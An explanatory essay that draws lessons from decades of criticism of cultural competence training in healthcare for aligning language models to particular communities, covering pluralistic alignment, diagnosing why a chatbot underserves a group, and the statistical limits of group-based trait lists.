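# Lessons from the cultural competence critique for aligning AI models to particular communities

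## What cultural competence was, and what it means to align a model to a community

Cultural competence is the knowledge, attitudes and skills meant to help a clinician or institution serve patients of different cultures well. The idea took hold in American health and social services in the 1980s, and courses on it later spread through medicine and nursing in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Anthropologists, clinicians and Indigenous scholars have criticised those courses for decades. They object that the training stereotypes patients, leaves unclear who speaks for a group, and has rarely been shown to benefit patients.

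Developers of artificial intelligence now attempt something similar. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers people of many cultures, and researchers are increasingly trying to make its answers fit particular groups. Community-specific alignment means shaping a model's behaviour to the values, norms or preferences of one identified group, such as a nation, a faith, a people or a town. It requires describing the group, deciding who speaks for it and finding out whether its members end up better off. Health services have some forty years of experience with these tasks, much of it discouraging.

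### Unequal care and the training that followed

The most cited definition of cultural competence comes from a monograph on children's mental health, *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989). It covered severely disturbed African American, Asian American, Hispanic and Native American children. Cross and colleagues reported that a disturbed Black adolescent would probably end up in the juvenile justice system, while a white one would get a referral for treatment. Native American children went untreated, or the authorities took them from their families and tribes. Clinicians often assessed Hispanic children in a language other than their own, and Asian children seldom came to the attention of services.

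Adult medicine had comparable problems. In *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence*, Tervalon and Murray-García (1998) cite a study of one emergency department where Latino patients with broken long bones were half as likely as white patients to receive pain relief, regardless of their language or insurance. Communication with patients was also a problem. In one study, physicians initiated over 90 percent of the questions, and in another, poor and minority patients wanted as much information as other patients but got less.

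Cross and colleagues defined cultural competence as "a set of congruent behaviors, attitudes, and policies" that lets a service, an agency or a group of professionals work effectively across cultures. They placed agencies on a six-point scale. The lowest point is cultural destructiveness, meaning policies that damage a culture and its people. The next points are incapacity, blindness (the belief that culture makes no difference), pre-competence, competence and proficiency, where an agency does its own research and develops new treatments. A competent agency would value diversity, examine its own culture, watch for friction between cultures, build cultural knowledge into its routines and adapt its services. Little of this concerns what a single clinician knows. Cross and colleagues also called for community control of services, through seats on boards, administrative teams and the committees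 that plan and evaluate programmes.

Cultural competence spread mostly as training for individuals. Cross and colleagues had predicted that most professionals would ignore calls for such training unless licensing standards required it. In autumn 2002, Focal Point's *Reflecting on Cultural Competence* described their model as the framework for numerous training efforts. In the 1990s, the Pew Health Professions Commission had wanted cultural sensitivity in every student's education, and the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, had counted an understanding of patients' belief systems as part of good primary care. According to *Health workforce cultural competency interventions* (Jongen, McCalman and Bainbridge, 2018), the institute's 2002 report *Unequal Treatment* documented worse care for ethnic and racial minorities and established training as an important remedy.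 *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required* (Curtis, Jones and colleagues, 2019) records that some jurisdictions have since written cultural competence into licensing law and into accreditation standards for the health professions.

Jongen and colleagues reviewed 64 evaluated interventions from 2006 to 2015 in the four countries. Half targeted health workers or students, and only ten targeted whole organisations or systems. Of the eleven training programmes for the existing workforce, five taught skills for any cross-cultural encounter, such as asking patients what they think caused their illness. The other six taught the beliefs and behaviours of particular groups. Such content easily becomes a trait list, a catalogue of beliefs and behaviours attributed to a group and used to predict what an individual member wants.

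The best-known criticism was that trait lists are essentialist, meaning they treat a group as having a fixed set of traits that all its members share because they are members. Loue and Nicholas (2023), in *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model*, trace this error to early definitions that took cultures to be static and uniform. Cross and colleagues had themselves warned that professionals who learn about a culture tend to replace old stereotypes with new ones, so the criticism applies more to the courses than to the founding text.

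A less prominent complaint concerns authority. Loue and Nicholas note that a course on a group's customs makes the clinician the holder of knowledge about the patient. Someone has to supply that knowledge, and hiring members of the group does not settle who that should be. Cross and colleagues observed that formal education tends to draw minority professionals into the dominant society's values, so their credentials can lead the people they are supposed to represent to distrust them.

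The remaining complaint is about results. Trainees commonly know more after a course, but Jongen and colleagues concluded that effects beyond practitioners' knowledge and attitudes are still unclear.

### Humility, safety and structure

Three alternatives grew out of these objections, and each moves attention away from the patient's customs to something else.

Tervalon and Murray-García, two physicians in California, proposed cultural humility, which consists of lifelong self-criticism, correcting imbalances of power between doctor and patient, and learning from the patient instead of mastering facts about groups. They describe a case from their own experience in which a Latina woman lay moaning some hours after surgery, and a visiting Latino physician remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. Her nurse, who had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic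 patients exaggerate pain, dismissed the remark. The training did harm because it gave the nurse a reason to disregard the evidence at the bedside.

Tervalon and Murray-García accept that clinicians need cultural knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of "coining", a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves linear marks on the skin, may mistake a treated child for an abused one. But they object to the idea that this learning has an endpoint, a finite body of facts that a trainee masters and an examiner checks. They also doubt that missing facts explain unequal care. In a follow-up study at the hospital where Latino patients had received less pain relief, doctors rated the pain of Latino and white patients with the same kind of injury equally. The doctors apparently recognised the pain, so a lesson on how Latinos express it would not have made the treatment more equal.

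Cultural safety comes from nursing in New Zealand. In 1988 a first-year student from the Indigenous Māori people pointed out that her teachers talked about legal, ethical and clinical safety, and asked, "but what about Cultural Safety?" The Māori nurse and educator Irihapeti Ramsden developed the idea into a theory and a curriculum. In *Cultural Safety and Nursing Education in Aotearoa and Te Waipounamu* (2002), Ramsden explains that the person receiving care decides whether it is safe, while the nurse examines his or her own power, prejudice and history. She chose the word "safety" because it is subjective and so leaves the judgement to the patient. In one of her examples, a nurse recognises his own homophobia and chooses not to work in HIV care, a safe choice that requires no facts about gay patients.

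Ramsden contrasted cultural safety with transcultural nursing, an American approach that trains nurses in the customs of ethnic groups. She argued that knowing Māori greetings does little for a patient in an urban psychiatric ward. Many Māori had also lost their own traditions through colonisation, and she argued that a nurse who arrives as an expert in those traditions adds to the loss. She used "culture" to mean any difference between nurse and patient, including class, age, sexuality and disability. Cultural safety became a requirement for registration as a nurse or midwife in New Zealand, but it was controversial, and press campaigns in 1993 and 1995 led to four major inquiries. Curtis and colleagues, in a review for the country's medical council, later recommended the same approach for doctors. They argue that unequal care comes from unequal power, bias and institutional racism, not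 from ignorance of other cultures. They also judge cultural safety by measurable progress towards equal health, a test that Ramsden's patient-centred definition lacks.

In *Structural competency*, Metzl and Hansen (2014) define the term as a trained ability to see how symptoms and attitudes in the clinic result from decisions made far outside it, about matters such as food supply, zoning and insurance. They discuss a standard teaching case about Mrs. Jones, an African American woman in her sixties who arrives late and does not take her blood pressure tablets as prescribed. A conventional course would have students ask about her background and her attitudes to medication. Metzl and Hansen would also have them find out what her prescriptions cost, where she can fill them, and which policies limit the doctor's time with her. Students would still consider culture, but not as the default explanation.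 Metzl and Hansen list five skills: recognising the structures that shape a consultation, learning a vocabulary for them from outside medicine, restating "cultural" explanations in structural terms, imagining structural interventions, and staying humble about all of these.

### How a language model comes to favour some answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at guessing the next word or part of a word. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who wrote that text often don't know they contributed. At this stage the model can continue any passage, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful.

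Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Some of these data are examples of good answers. Others are preference data, which record which of several responses to a request human annotators picked, or how they ranked them. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the preference data to train a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

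In its usual form, this method gives an answer the same score no matter who is asking. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that it fits the model to an "average" human preference and treats disagreement as noise. Suppose a hundred annotators compare two replies to a young woman whose parents oppose her moving out. Eighty prefer the reply that stresses her independence, and twenty prefer the one that begins with her duties to her family. The first reply gets the higher score, and the model learns to give it to everyone. If the twenty include nearly every annotator from one community, the model will give that community the answer it likes less almost every time, despite an overall approval rate of 80 percent.

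The average also depends on who the annotators are and which values they are instructed to apply. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients, rather than annotators, often choose those values. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies that found many models lean towards the views of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design models that serve people with different values, instead of models that fit one averaged set of preferences. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three things a pluralistic model might do, and their terms became the field's standard vocabulary. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

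*Overton pluralism* means showing the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", which in political science is the range of policies a public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the car-free streets, the model would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving things as they are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers meet that standard, and a poor decision can present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

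*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective. If a user or developer tells the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, for example, the model should reason consistently from that priority. The perspective can also be a group's, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad group labels may then hide differences among the people they describe. Critics of cultural competence made the same complaint about trait lists.

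*Distributional pluralism* means matching how often a population gives each answer. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change, then the model, asked many times, should give those answers in those shares. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ for group $g$, and the right side is the share of people in that group who give it. This suits simulated surveys. It suits advice much less well, since one person asking one question would get an answer drawn by lot, and a harmful opinion would turn up as often as people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that ordinary alignment training makes models worse at this kind of matching, and course slides from Stanford University report the same for more recent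 methods.

A model can match a whole population well while getting every group within it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that half the population chooses A.

### Between one model for everyone and one for each person

Community-specific alignment sits between offering all users the same behaviour, which has the averaging problem just described, and personalization, where a system adapts to each individual. Of the three forms, it is closest to steering, with a group as the chosen perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that apply the policies of particular organisations, also places its version of the task near steering. Some designs combine levels. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for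 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that joins a general model to several smaller community-specific ones and merges their outputs.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system may predict one user's preferences accurately without representing the disagreements in any population, and that a system that matches a population may still answer a given member badly. A community is also a population, with its own factions and dissenters, so it matters whether a community's model can show the range of views inside the community. Hardly anyone seems to have checked this. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a pluralistic aim and a real human group to measure it against, and none of them tested coverage of the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

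### Clinician and model compared

AI researchers themselves have made the comparison with healthcare. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) explicitly draw on cultural competence as developed in healthcare, and they cite Cross. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) adopt a standard definition with three parts: awareness of one's own position, knowledge of a culture, and skill in using that knowledge. AI research has also taken up some of the criticism. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a catalogue of what language models should be able to do, includes "avoiding essentialism" in its definition of cultural competence.

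Both fields also struggle to say what competence would look like in practice, as Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) observe in *Culture is Not Trivia*. Of the 57 AI papers on culture in their sample, 36 percent used nationality as a stand-in for culture. They also found little work on systems that reflect on their own assumptions, so in borrowing the idea of cultural competence, AI research has favoured knowledge and skill over awareness, much as the clinical courses did.

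In other respects a model is unlike a nurse or a doctor, most obviously in scale. A nurse with a wrong idea about Hispanic patients harms the people on her ward, and a colleague with a different idea may correct her. A popular model applies the same wrong idea to millions of people, and someone who seeks a second opinion may well get the same model in another product.

Clinical courses also assumed that clinicians lacked information. A model has usually learned a lot about diets, festivals and etiquette from its training text, some of it stereotype, before anyone tries to teach it about a community, so more facts may do little to help. Varadarajan and colleagues gave models health questions from simulated patients of six cultures. With no information about the patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 24.8 percent of the checks for fit to that patient's preferences. When the researchers told it which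 norms the patient followed or avoided, it met only 36.1 percent. The exact scores are uncertain because GPT-5.2 also did the grading and agreed with two human annotators only 64 and 62 percent of the time. Newer models may also do better. Still, it is hard to attribute a low score to a lack of information when the model has been given the relevant facts.

A model is easier to retrain than a clinician. Tervalon and Murray-García ask each clinician for a lifetime of self-criticism, which no institution can simply instil. A developer can change a model, test the old and new versions on the same thousand questions, and withdraw the new one if it does worse. But an update made for other reasons can also undo behaviour that a community had checked and accepted. A model also has no professional standing to lose and no history with the patient's people to reckon with. Ramsden tells the nurse to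 examine her own power. For a model, that instruction has to apply to the people who choose the training data and the annotators' guidelines. Ziems and colleagues note that most users have little influence over those choices.

Loue and Nicholas describe cultural humility as resting on relationships, and Ramsden thought that everything in nursing depended on an early, often unspoken moment of trust, without which patients keep hiding what makes them different. A person may use a chatbot only once, and many conversations end after one question. Some products now keep a memory of earlier conversations, which Ziems and colleagues count among the ways users can adapt a model to themselves. The system can then use what a person has already told it about family or faith, but the person still doesn't have a clinician who knows them and has to answer to them at the next appointment.

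## Checking whether culture is the problem

*Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes a Mexican father in California who was not bringing his four-year-old son to the clinic regularly. Father and son both had HIV, and the boy's mother had died of AIDS a year earlier. The clinicians assumed that the father understood the illness in some radically different, Mexican way, and the paediatrician asked a medical anthropologist for help. The anthropologist found that the father had a nearly complete understanding of HIV and its treatment, mostly thanks to a local nonprofit for Mexican-American patients. But he drove a bus for very low pay, often on late-night shifts, and had no time to bring the boy in as often as the doctors asked.

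Teaching the clinicians about Mexican health beliefs would not have helped this family, but more flexible appointments might have. A developer fitting a model to a community can also mistake a practical problem for a cultural one, so the first step is to find out what is going wrong.

### What a cultural explanation can hide

*Understanding competing discourses as a basis for promoting equity* uses the word "culturalism" for the habit of treating a narrow, stereotyped idea of culture as the main reason for a group's health or social problems. This habit is convenient for institutions because it places the problem in the patient rather than in things the institution could change, such as its opening hours. Training may encourage it. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 37 courses for mental health workers. About 65 percent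 covered race or ethnicity and just over half covered discrimination and prejudice, but only 13.5 percent covered socioeconomic status. The guidance, written for European psychiatrists, accepts much of the criticism and adds structural competency to the curriculum.

The bus driver is only one case, and critics of cultural competence chose it. Records from Geneva's university hospitals give a broader picture. Clinicians there can call in a consultant when they suspect that "something cultural" is interfering with care. *The relevance of clinical ethnography* (Dominicé Dao, Inglin and colleagues, 2018) reviews 236 such requests made over ten years. Over a third asked for help in getting a patient to follow treatment, a problem doctors have with patients of every origin. The consultants could note several problems per case. They found social, economic or administrative difficulties in 51 percent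 of cases, differences in beliefs about illness in 45 percent and language barriers in 41 percent. In 10 percent they noted the clinicians' own disbelief or prejudice. Other consultants might have classed the cases differently. Still, the figures support both sides, since clinicians who suspected culture often had a patient with money or permit problems, but in nearly half the cases there was also a real difference in beliefs.

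The two painkiller studies that Tervalon and Murray-García cite show that prejudice is harder to establish than poverty. *Ethnicity as a Risk Factor for Inadequate Emergency Department Analgesia* (Todd, Samaroo and Hoffman, 1993) examined the records of 139 patients from one Los Angeles hospital, only 31 of them Hispanic. The Hispanic patients were about twice as likely as the white patients to receive no painkiller. Measured differences in the patients, injuries and doctors did not account for the gap, but its size is uncertain because there were so few Hispanic patients.

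In the follow-up, *The Effect of Ethnicity on Physician Estimates of Pain Severity*, Todd, Lee and Hoffman (1994) asked 207 patients with an injured arm or leg, and their doctors, to mark the severity of the pain on a visual scale. The doctors' marks averaged 33.6 millimetres for white patients and 29.7 for Hispanic patients, a difference small enough to be chance, and the two groups' own marks were almost identical. This counts against misjudged pain as the cause, but it doesn't show what the cause is. Tervalon and Murray-García blame practitioners' attitudes and racism, but Todd and colleagues did not measure attitudes and concluded only that other explanations needed study.

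Later results are mixed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription*, which covers a national American sample from 1997 to 1999, reports no link between race and receiving any painkiller. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Limb Fractures* reports that Hispanic children were more likely than white children to get a painkiller but less likely to get an opioid. In *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, Jehle, Paul and colleagues (2024) found that a gap in opioid treatment between Black and white patients with broken long bones had closed. In 2003–2008, 14.4 percent of Black patients and 20.7 percent of white patients received opioids. By 2021–2023 the figures were 45.0 and 44.8 percent. They suggest that national pain standards, payments that rewarded fast pain treatment and greater awareness of disparities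 may all have helped. They did not test this, and some of the same pressures also drove up opioid use overall. But if they are right, rules that applied to every patient helped close the gap without anyone learning how a particular group expresses pain.

Hester (2012), in *The promise and paradox of cultural competence*, takes the argument furthest. She holds that cultural competence cannot end unequal treatment because it doesn't address how race and racism work in American society. If the field accepted the lessons of critical race scholarship, she argues, it would have to change both its theory and its name. One finding from *Interventions to improve cultural competency in healthcare*, a review of earlier reviews, supports her. Some of those reviews discussed racism and bias, but none of the underlying studies measured either as an outcome. A course could therefore meet all its targets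 without reducing discrimination. However, whether racism is the problem needs checking in each case, just as it does with culture. Racism may well have contributed to the bus driver's low pay, but the clinic could have helped him by changing its hours.

### When culture does matter

Kleinman and Benson also describe a case in which culture was central. Miss Lin, a 24-year-old graduate student from China, developed palpitations, dizziness and headaches in the United States. A psychiatrist diagnosed a mixture of depression and anxiety, and she improved over six weeks of antidepressants and therapy. Then she dropped out of treatment and refused all further contact. She had a cousin in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she could not accept having a mental disorder herself. She pointed out that people in China would call her condition neurasthenia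 or a stress-related illness. Her clinicians got back in touch and used that term.

She left because of the words used for her diagnosis, even though the treatment had been working. Kleinman and Benson add that many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression, so clinicians can't assume the next Chinese patient will react as she did. They also warn against expecting a problem to disappear once its cultural root is found.

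Several causes are often present at once. One of the Geneva patients was a young immigrant with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, who hid her illness from her community. Her doctor wanted to know why she and her family saw the illness so negatively. The reason was partly cultural, because she and her mother feared that news of it would ruin her chances of marriage. But her younger sister had been interpreting, and the patient was reluctant to speak openly in front of her. Dominicé Dao and colleagues list a professional interpreter among the main recommendations. A clinic will have trouble learning what a patient values if it doesn't fix a language problem.

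### Five reasons a model may serve a community badly

A model may serve a community poorly because it is weak in the language, lacks local knowledge, costs too much, is hard to access, discriminates, or favours values that the community does not share. Only the last problem clearly calls for community-specific alignment.

In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) asked Latin Americans about health chatbots, and cost and access were prominent in the answers. They held eight day-long workshops with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Britain. After a pilot that mixed lay people with health and computing professionals, the two groups met separately so that both would speak freely. Small groups made up stories about line drawings of people talking about health, which let participants use their own experience without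 revealing it. In the afternoon, each small group talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and played a character from the group's story. The groups then discussed what such a system should and should not do.

The researchers were looking for places where a chatbot might clash with local culture, but the most prominent theme among the obstacles to care was money. People could not afford medicine, treatment, transport or a day off work. Distance came next, followed by clinics without doctors and pharmacies without supplies. Language seems to have been a smaller problem, at least in Argentina, where participants said the chatbot coped with local slang. Family was important everywhere. A participant in Lima said that clinics turn away old people who come without their children, and one in Huancayo described young wives living with in-laws who saw no need to give birth in a health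 centre. The workshops can't show how common any of this is, since they reached only Spanish speakers who could spare a day.

Peters and colleagues imagine a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose house has no glass in the windows and frequent power cuts. The advice would feel culturally inappropriate, but it fails because of money and infrastructure. They conclude that designers should stop separating culture from economics, politics and geography. That fairly describes how users experience bad advice, but anyone fixing the chatbot still needs the distinction, because a chatbot trained on the community's values could easily still recommend the air filter.

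Language and local knowledge are also easy to confuse. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe two camps among researchers. One treats any change in a medical answer between languages as an error. It can cite tests of mental health questions in which two models gave more stigmatising answers and underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese rather than English. The other camp holds that the right answer can depend on the place. It can cite a chatbot for Indian women whose dietary advice lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in America. The first example looks like a language failure, while in the second the marking scheme was not based on local knowledge. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions with one correct answer everywhere from questions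 whose answers may vary.

In a survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, at least 75 percent of the anthropologists in each country wanted answers to adapt to the culture of the language rather than stay the same in every language. Medical professionals were more divided. In Germany, 65 percent wanted the same answer in every language, while in the United States 57 percent preferred adaptation. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the results don't show whether they were thinking of the medical content or the manner of speaking. No one had tested which approach serves patients better.

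Models with better language skills do not always match the values of that language's speakers more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma models and three from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on topics such as family, work and religion, then compared the share of imagined people in favour of each topic with real answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Gemma models with better language skills matched the survey answers better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. Better language skills had no clear relationship with the match in Danish or Portuguese, and went with a worse match in Dutch.

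A stronger predictor was self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers expressed the same opinions when a question was repeated. All six models were less consistent than repeated samples of human answers, and even the best correlations with the survey were only about 0.4. Some answers that seem to reflect another culture's values may therefore be noise. Newer models may be more consistent, and a model that matches a survey doesn't necessarily give good advice. But a developer can't assume that a model fluent in Danish will also reflect what Danes think.

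### A worked example: the clinic chatbot

Suppose a city clinic offers a chatbot for questions between appointments. English-speaking patients rate its answers 4.4 out of 5 on average, and Spanish-speaking patients from Peru rate them 3.6. A staff member proposes retraining the chatbot on Peruvian values. Before doing so, the clinic should check that the two groups ask similar questions, since a group with harder questions may give lower ratings to an equally good service. It can then run five comparisons, each changing one thing.

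| Possible cause | What stays the same | What changes | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language performance | Question, patient's details, location | English or Spanish | Bilingual clinicians find more errors or omissions in the Spanish answers |
| Missing local knowledge | Language, patient's values and wishes | Location, with its own foods, pharmacies and guidelines | The answer gets local facts wrong, or stays the same where it should differ |
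| Price and access | Content of the advice | Cost of following it, such as paid or free test strips | Patients follow the advice more often, and rate it higher, when it costs less |
| Discrimination | Question, language, location, medical facts | Patient's name or stated ethnicity | The recommended care changes for no medical reason |
| Different values | Language, facts, cost | Whether the answer starts from the patient's own choice or the family's view | The two groups prefer different answers |

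In the language comparison, both versions of each question must state where the patient lives. Otherwise the model may answer the Spanish version as if the patient lived in Spain or Mexico, and an answer that is correct there will look like an error. The clinic should also ask the chatbot each question several times, because differences between languages mean little if the answers vary just as much within one language.

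To detect discrimination, the clinic has to compare both the care the chatbot recommends and how serious it judges the problem to be. The Los Angeles doctors rated pain about equally in a hospital where treatment had been unequal. Clinicians should also decide beforehand which questions ought to have the same answer for everyone. Bui and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding a patient's demographic details often changed a model's answers to questions where those details should not matter, though they caution that some such changes may be appropriate. If the chatbot sends patients to a reception desk where staff treat Peruvians badly, testing the chatbot won't reveal it, so someone has to ask patients what happened next.

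The ratings leave out anyone who can't afford the mobile data to use the chatbot. Among those who do use it, suppose the Spanish answers prove accurate and changing the name makes no difference, but ratings rise to 4.2 once the chatbot knows local prices and suggests evening appointments. Then most of the gap was practical. Attributing the remaining 0.2 to culture just because nothing else is left on the list would be a mistake. To test whether culture explains it, the clinic needs the last comparison, with real patients making the choices. When Bui and colleagues had language models answer their survey in the role of medical professionals, the models chose the same answer in every language 84 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the actual professionals.

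## Describing the community without stereotyping its members

Once a clinic or developer has good reason to think that values are the problem, someone has to describe what the community values. Health educators did this for decades by listing what a community's members believe and do, and much of the criticism of cultural competence is about these trait lists.

### Making and using a trait list

Kleinman and Benson trace trait lists to medicine's frequent use of "culture" as a synonym for ethnicity, nationality or language. "The Mexican patient" is then assumed to have a fixed set of beliefs about illness, which training turns into "do's and don'ts". Their example is "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't." But millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims who avoid pork, and one of the two writers is Jewish and loves pork.

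Students learn such lists in lectures, and staff can look them up at work. In *A Critique of Cultural Competency in Health Care*, published by in-Training, medical student Jennifer Tsai describes a slide from her first year. It contrasted "Western culture", which attributes illness to biophysical or mechanical causes, with "many cultures of Africa or Asia", which attribute it to divine intervention, punishment or spirits. She also describes CultureVision, a subscription database that used the case of a Chinese patient in labour in its advertising. In that case, a staff member clicks on "Chinese", then on "Labor, Birth and Aftercare", and gets guidance within minutes without asking the patient anything.

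In 2014 Pearson published a nursing textbook, *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning*, with a page headed "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain". According to *People Are Freaking Out Over 'Racist' Theories In Nursing Textbook* (2017), the page began by urging nurses to approach each client "with cultural competence", then listed Arabs and Muslims, Asians, Blacks, Jews, Hispanics and Native Americans. It said that Jews "may be vocal and demand assistance" and that Native Americans may prefer medicine that a shaman has blessed. The excerpt in *Regarding the Pain of Others*, in Harper's (2018), adds that Chinese clients may not ask for medication because they don't want to take the nurse away from a more important task.

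In October 2017 Onyx Moore posted a photograph of the page on Facebook. Moore objected that the claims lacked evidence, lumped very different peoples together and encouraged nurses to ignore what a patient says. Moore also asked what a nurse should do if a Black Jew comes in. Pearson apologised within days. In a statement to Mic, printed in *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain*, the company said it had removed the passage from current, electronic and future editions and was checking its other nursing titles. It still called cultural attitudes to pain "an important topic" and blamed the way the material had been presented.

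Some lines on the page were flat statements, such as one that Hindus believe they must endure pain to prepare for a better next life, but many others contained "may". CultureVision's examples relied on "some" and "may", and Tsai points out that without those words they are plain stereotypes. Such hedges also make a line hard to use. "Hispanics may believe that pain is a form of punishment" is true even if only a handful of people believe it, so a nurse can't tell whether to expect the belief in five patients out of a hundred or in ninety-five.

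### False, wrong for the person, or demeaning

Someone who objects to a list of a group's traits may mean that it is false, that it is true on average but wrong about a particular patient, or that it demeans people even when it is accurate. Better data can correct a false claim, but they can't make an average true of every patient, and they may not satisfy someone who finds the description demeaning.

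The nurse in Tervalon and Murray-García's case, who "knew" from a course that Hispanic patients over-express pain, may have been misinformed. According to the Pearson page, Hispanics endure pain to enter heaven, which would lead a nurse to expect the opposite. Records of 1.2 million newly admitted residents of American nursing homes, used in *Pain Behaviors and Pain Treatments Among English- and Spanish-Speaking Hispanics* (Nielsen, Castañeda-Avila and Lapane, 2024), give her belief little support. Staff had recorded vocal complaints of pain for 29.1 percent of white English speakers, 17.1 percent of English-speaking Hispanics and 18.5 percent of Spanish-speaking Hispanics. But these figures show only what staff wrote down, and staff who discount Hispanic patients' complaints may also fail to record them.

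The language a person is speaking can also change how they express pain. In *Does pain hurt more in Spanish?*, an experiment with bilingual adults, participants who leaned towards Hispanic culture reported less pain in English than in Spanish. A nurse who speaks only English may therefore underestimate such a patient's pain.

The belief persists in other countries, about other groups. Some German hospital staff use a mock diagnosis, "Morbus Mediterraneus", for patients they think are exaggerating, often women from Mediterranean or migrant families. Pérez Rosal, Faber and Williams (2025), in *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany*, cite interviews in which patients and relatives described accusations of exaggerating pain as their most significant experience of racism in hospital. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it does not measure how often the label leads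 to worse treatment. In *Beyond challenges and enrichment*, nurses in Norway said that minority patients exaggerate pain, even though they had seen these patients react in different ways. One nurse contrasted a patient who listened to music while in pain with another who screamed, and a colleague found some patients so quiet that it was hard to tell how ill they were.

Even an accurate list can be demeaning. Tsai imagines a training note telling doctors that some white men watch football on Sundays and may be less likely to attend appointments then. The note is probably true but sounds absurd, which she attributes to medicine treating white patients as the norm and seeing only everyone else as having a "culture". Correcting the details would not help, since the offence lies in which groups get a list. Kleinman and Benson add that patients may find attention to their cultural difference intrusive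 and feel singled out by it.

A list can also present a group's traits as permanent, which is essentialism in the strict sense. "Most patients from this village currently prefer X" could be revised after next year's survey, whereas "These people prefer X because of who they are" implies that the preference can't change. The second claim also makes a member who prefers Y look like a defective example of the group instead of evidence against the claim.

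### How much a group label adds

Some generalisations about groups are true on average, and using them can satisfy more people. Suppose 100 members of group A and 100 of group B each prefer one of two responses, X or Y, and that 60 people in group A prefer X but only 40 in group B do. A system that gives everyone X satisfies 60 people in A and 40 in B, or 50 percent overall. A system that gives X to group A and Y to group B satisfies 60 people in each, or 60 percent overall.

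Nothing has changed for group A. In group B, 60 people now get the response they prefer and 40 no longer do. Across both groups, 80 people get the wrong response, and each of them would have got the right one if the system had put them in the other group. The system fails these people because of their label, even though its statistic is correct and more people overall now get the response they prefer.

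Statisticians describe the strength of a label by the share of all variation that it explains, written $\eta^2$ ("eta squared"). The share runs from 0, where the label tells you nothing about the answer, to 1, where it settles the answer completely. In the example, each group's figure lies 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}} = \frac{0.1^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.04$$

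Group membership explains 4 percent of the variation, and the other 96 percent is among members of the same group. "A prefers X, B prefers Y" leaves out this variation within groups. If the split were 95 to 5 instead of 60 to 40, the label would explain 81 percent, and acting on it would be right 95 times in 100. The size of the gap therefore matters a great deal, but trait lists almost never include it. It also matters whether it is possible to ask the person. A 60 percent success rate is useful for deciding which leaflets to print, but poor for a conversation in which one question would get the answer.

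### Group knowledge that protects patients

Some knowledge about groups is worth having even if it applies to few of their members. Coining, the example Tervalon and Murray-García used, means rubbing oiled skin hard with a coin or spoon to treat fever, colds or pain. It leaves lines of bruises that usually fade within two weeks. Darsha and Cohen (2020), in *New Onset of Linear Purpura on the Back*, describe a 45-year-old Vietnamese man who came to a skin clinic with bruises in the pattern of a pine tree. When they asked about the bruises, they learned that his family doctor had treated him for a presumed virus the day before. They warn that a clinician who mistakes such marks for child or elder abuse may call protective services.

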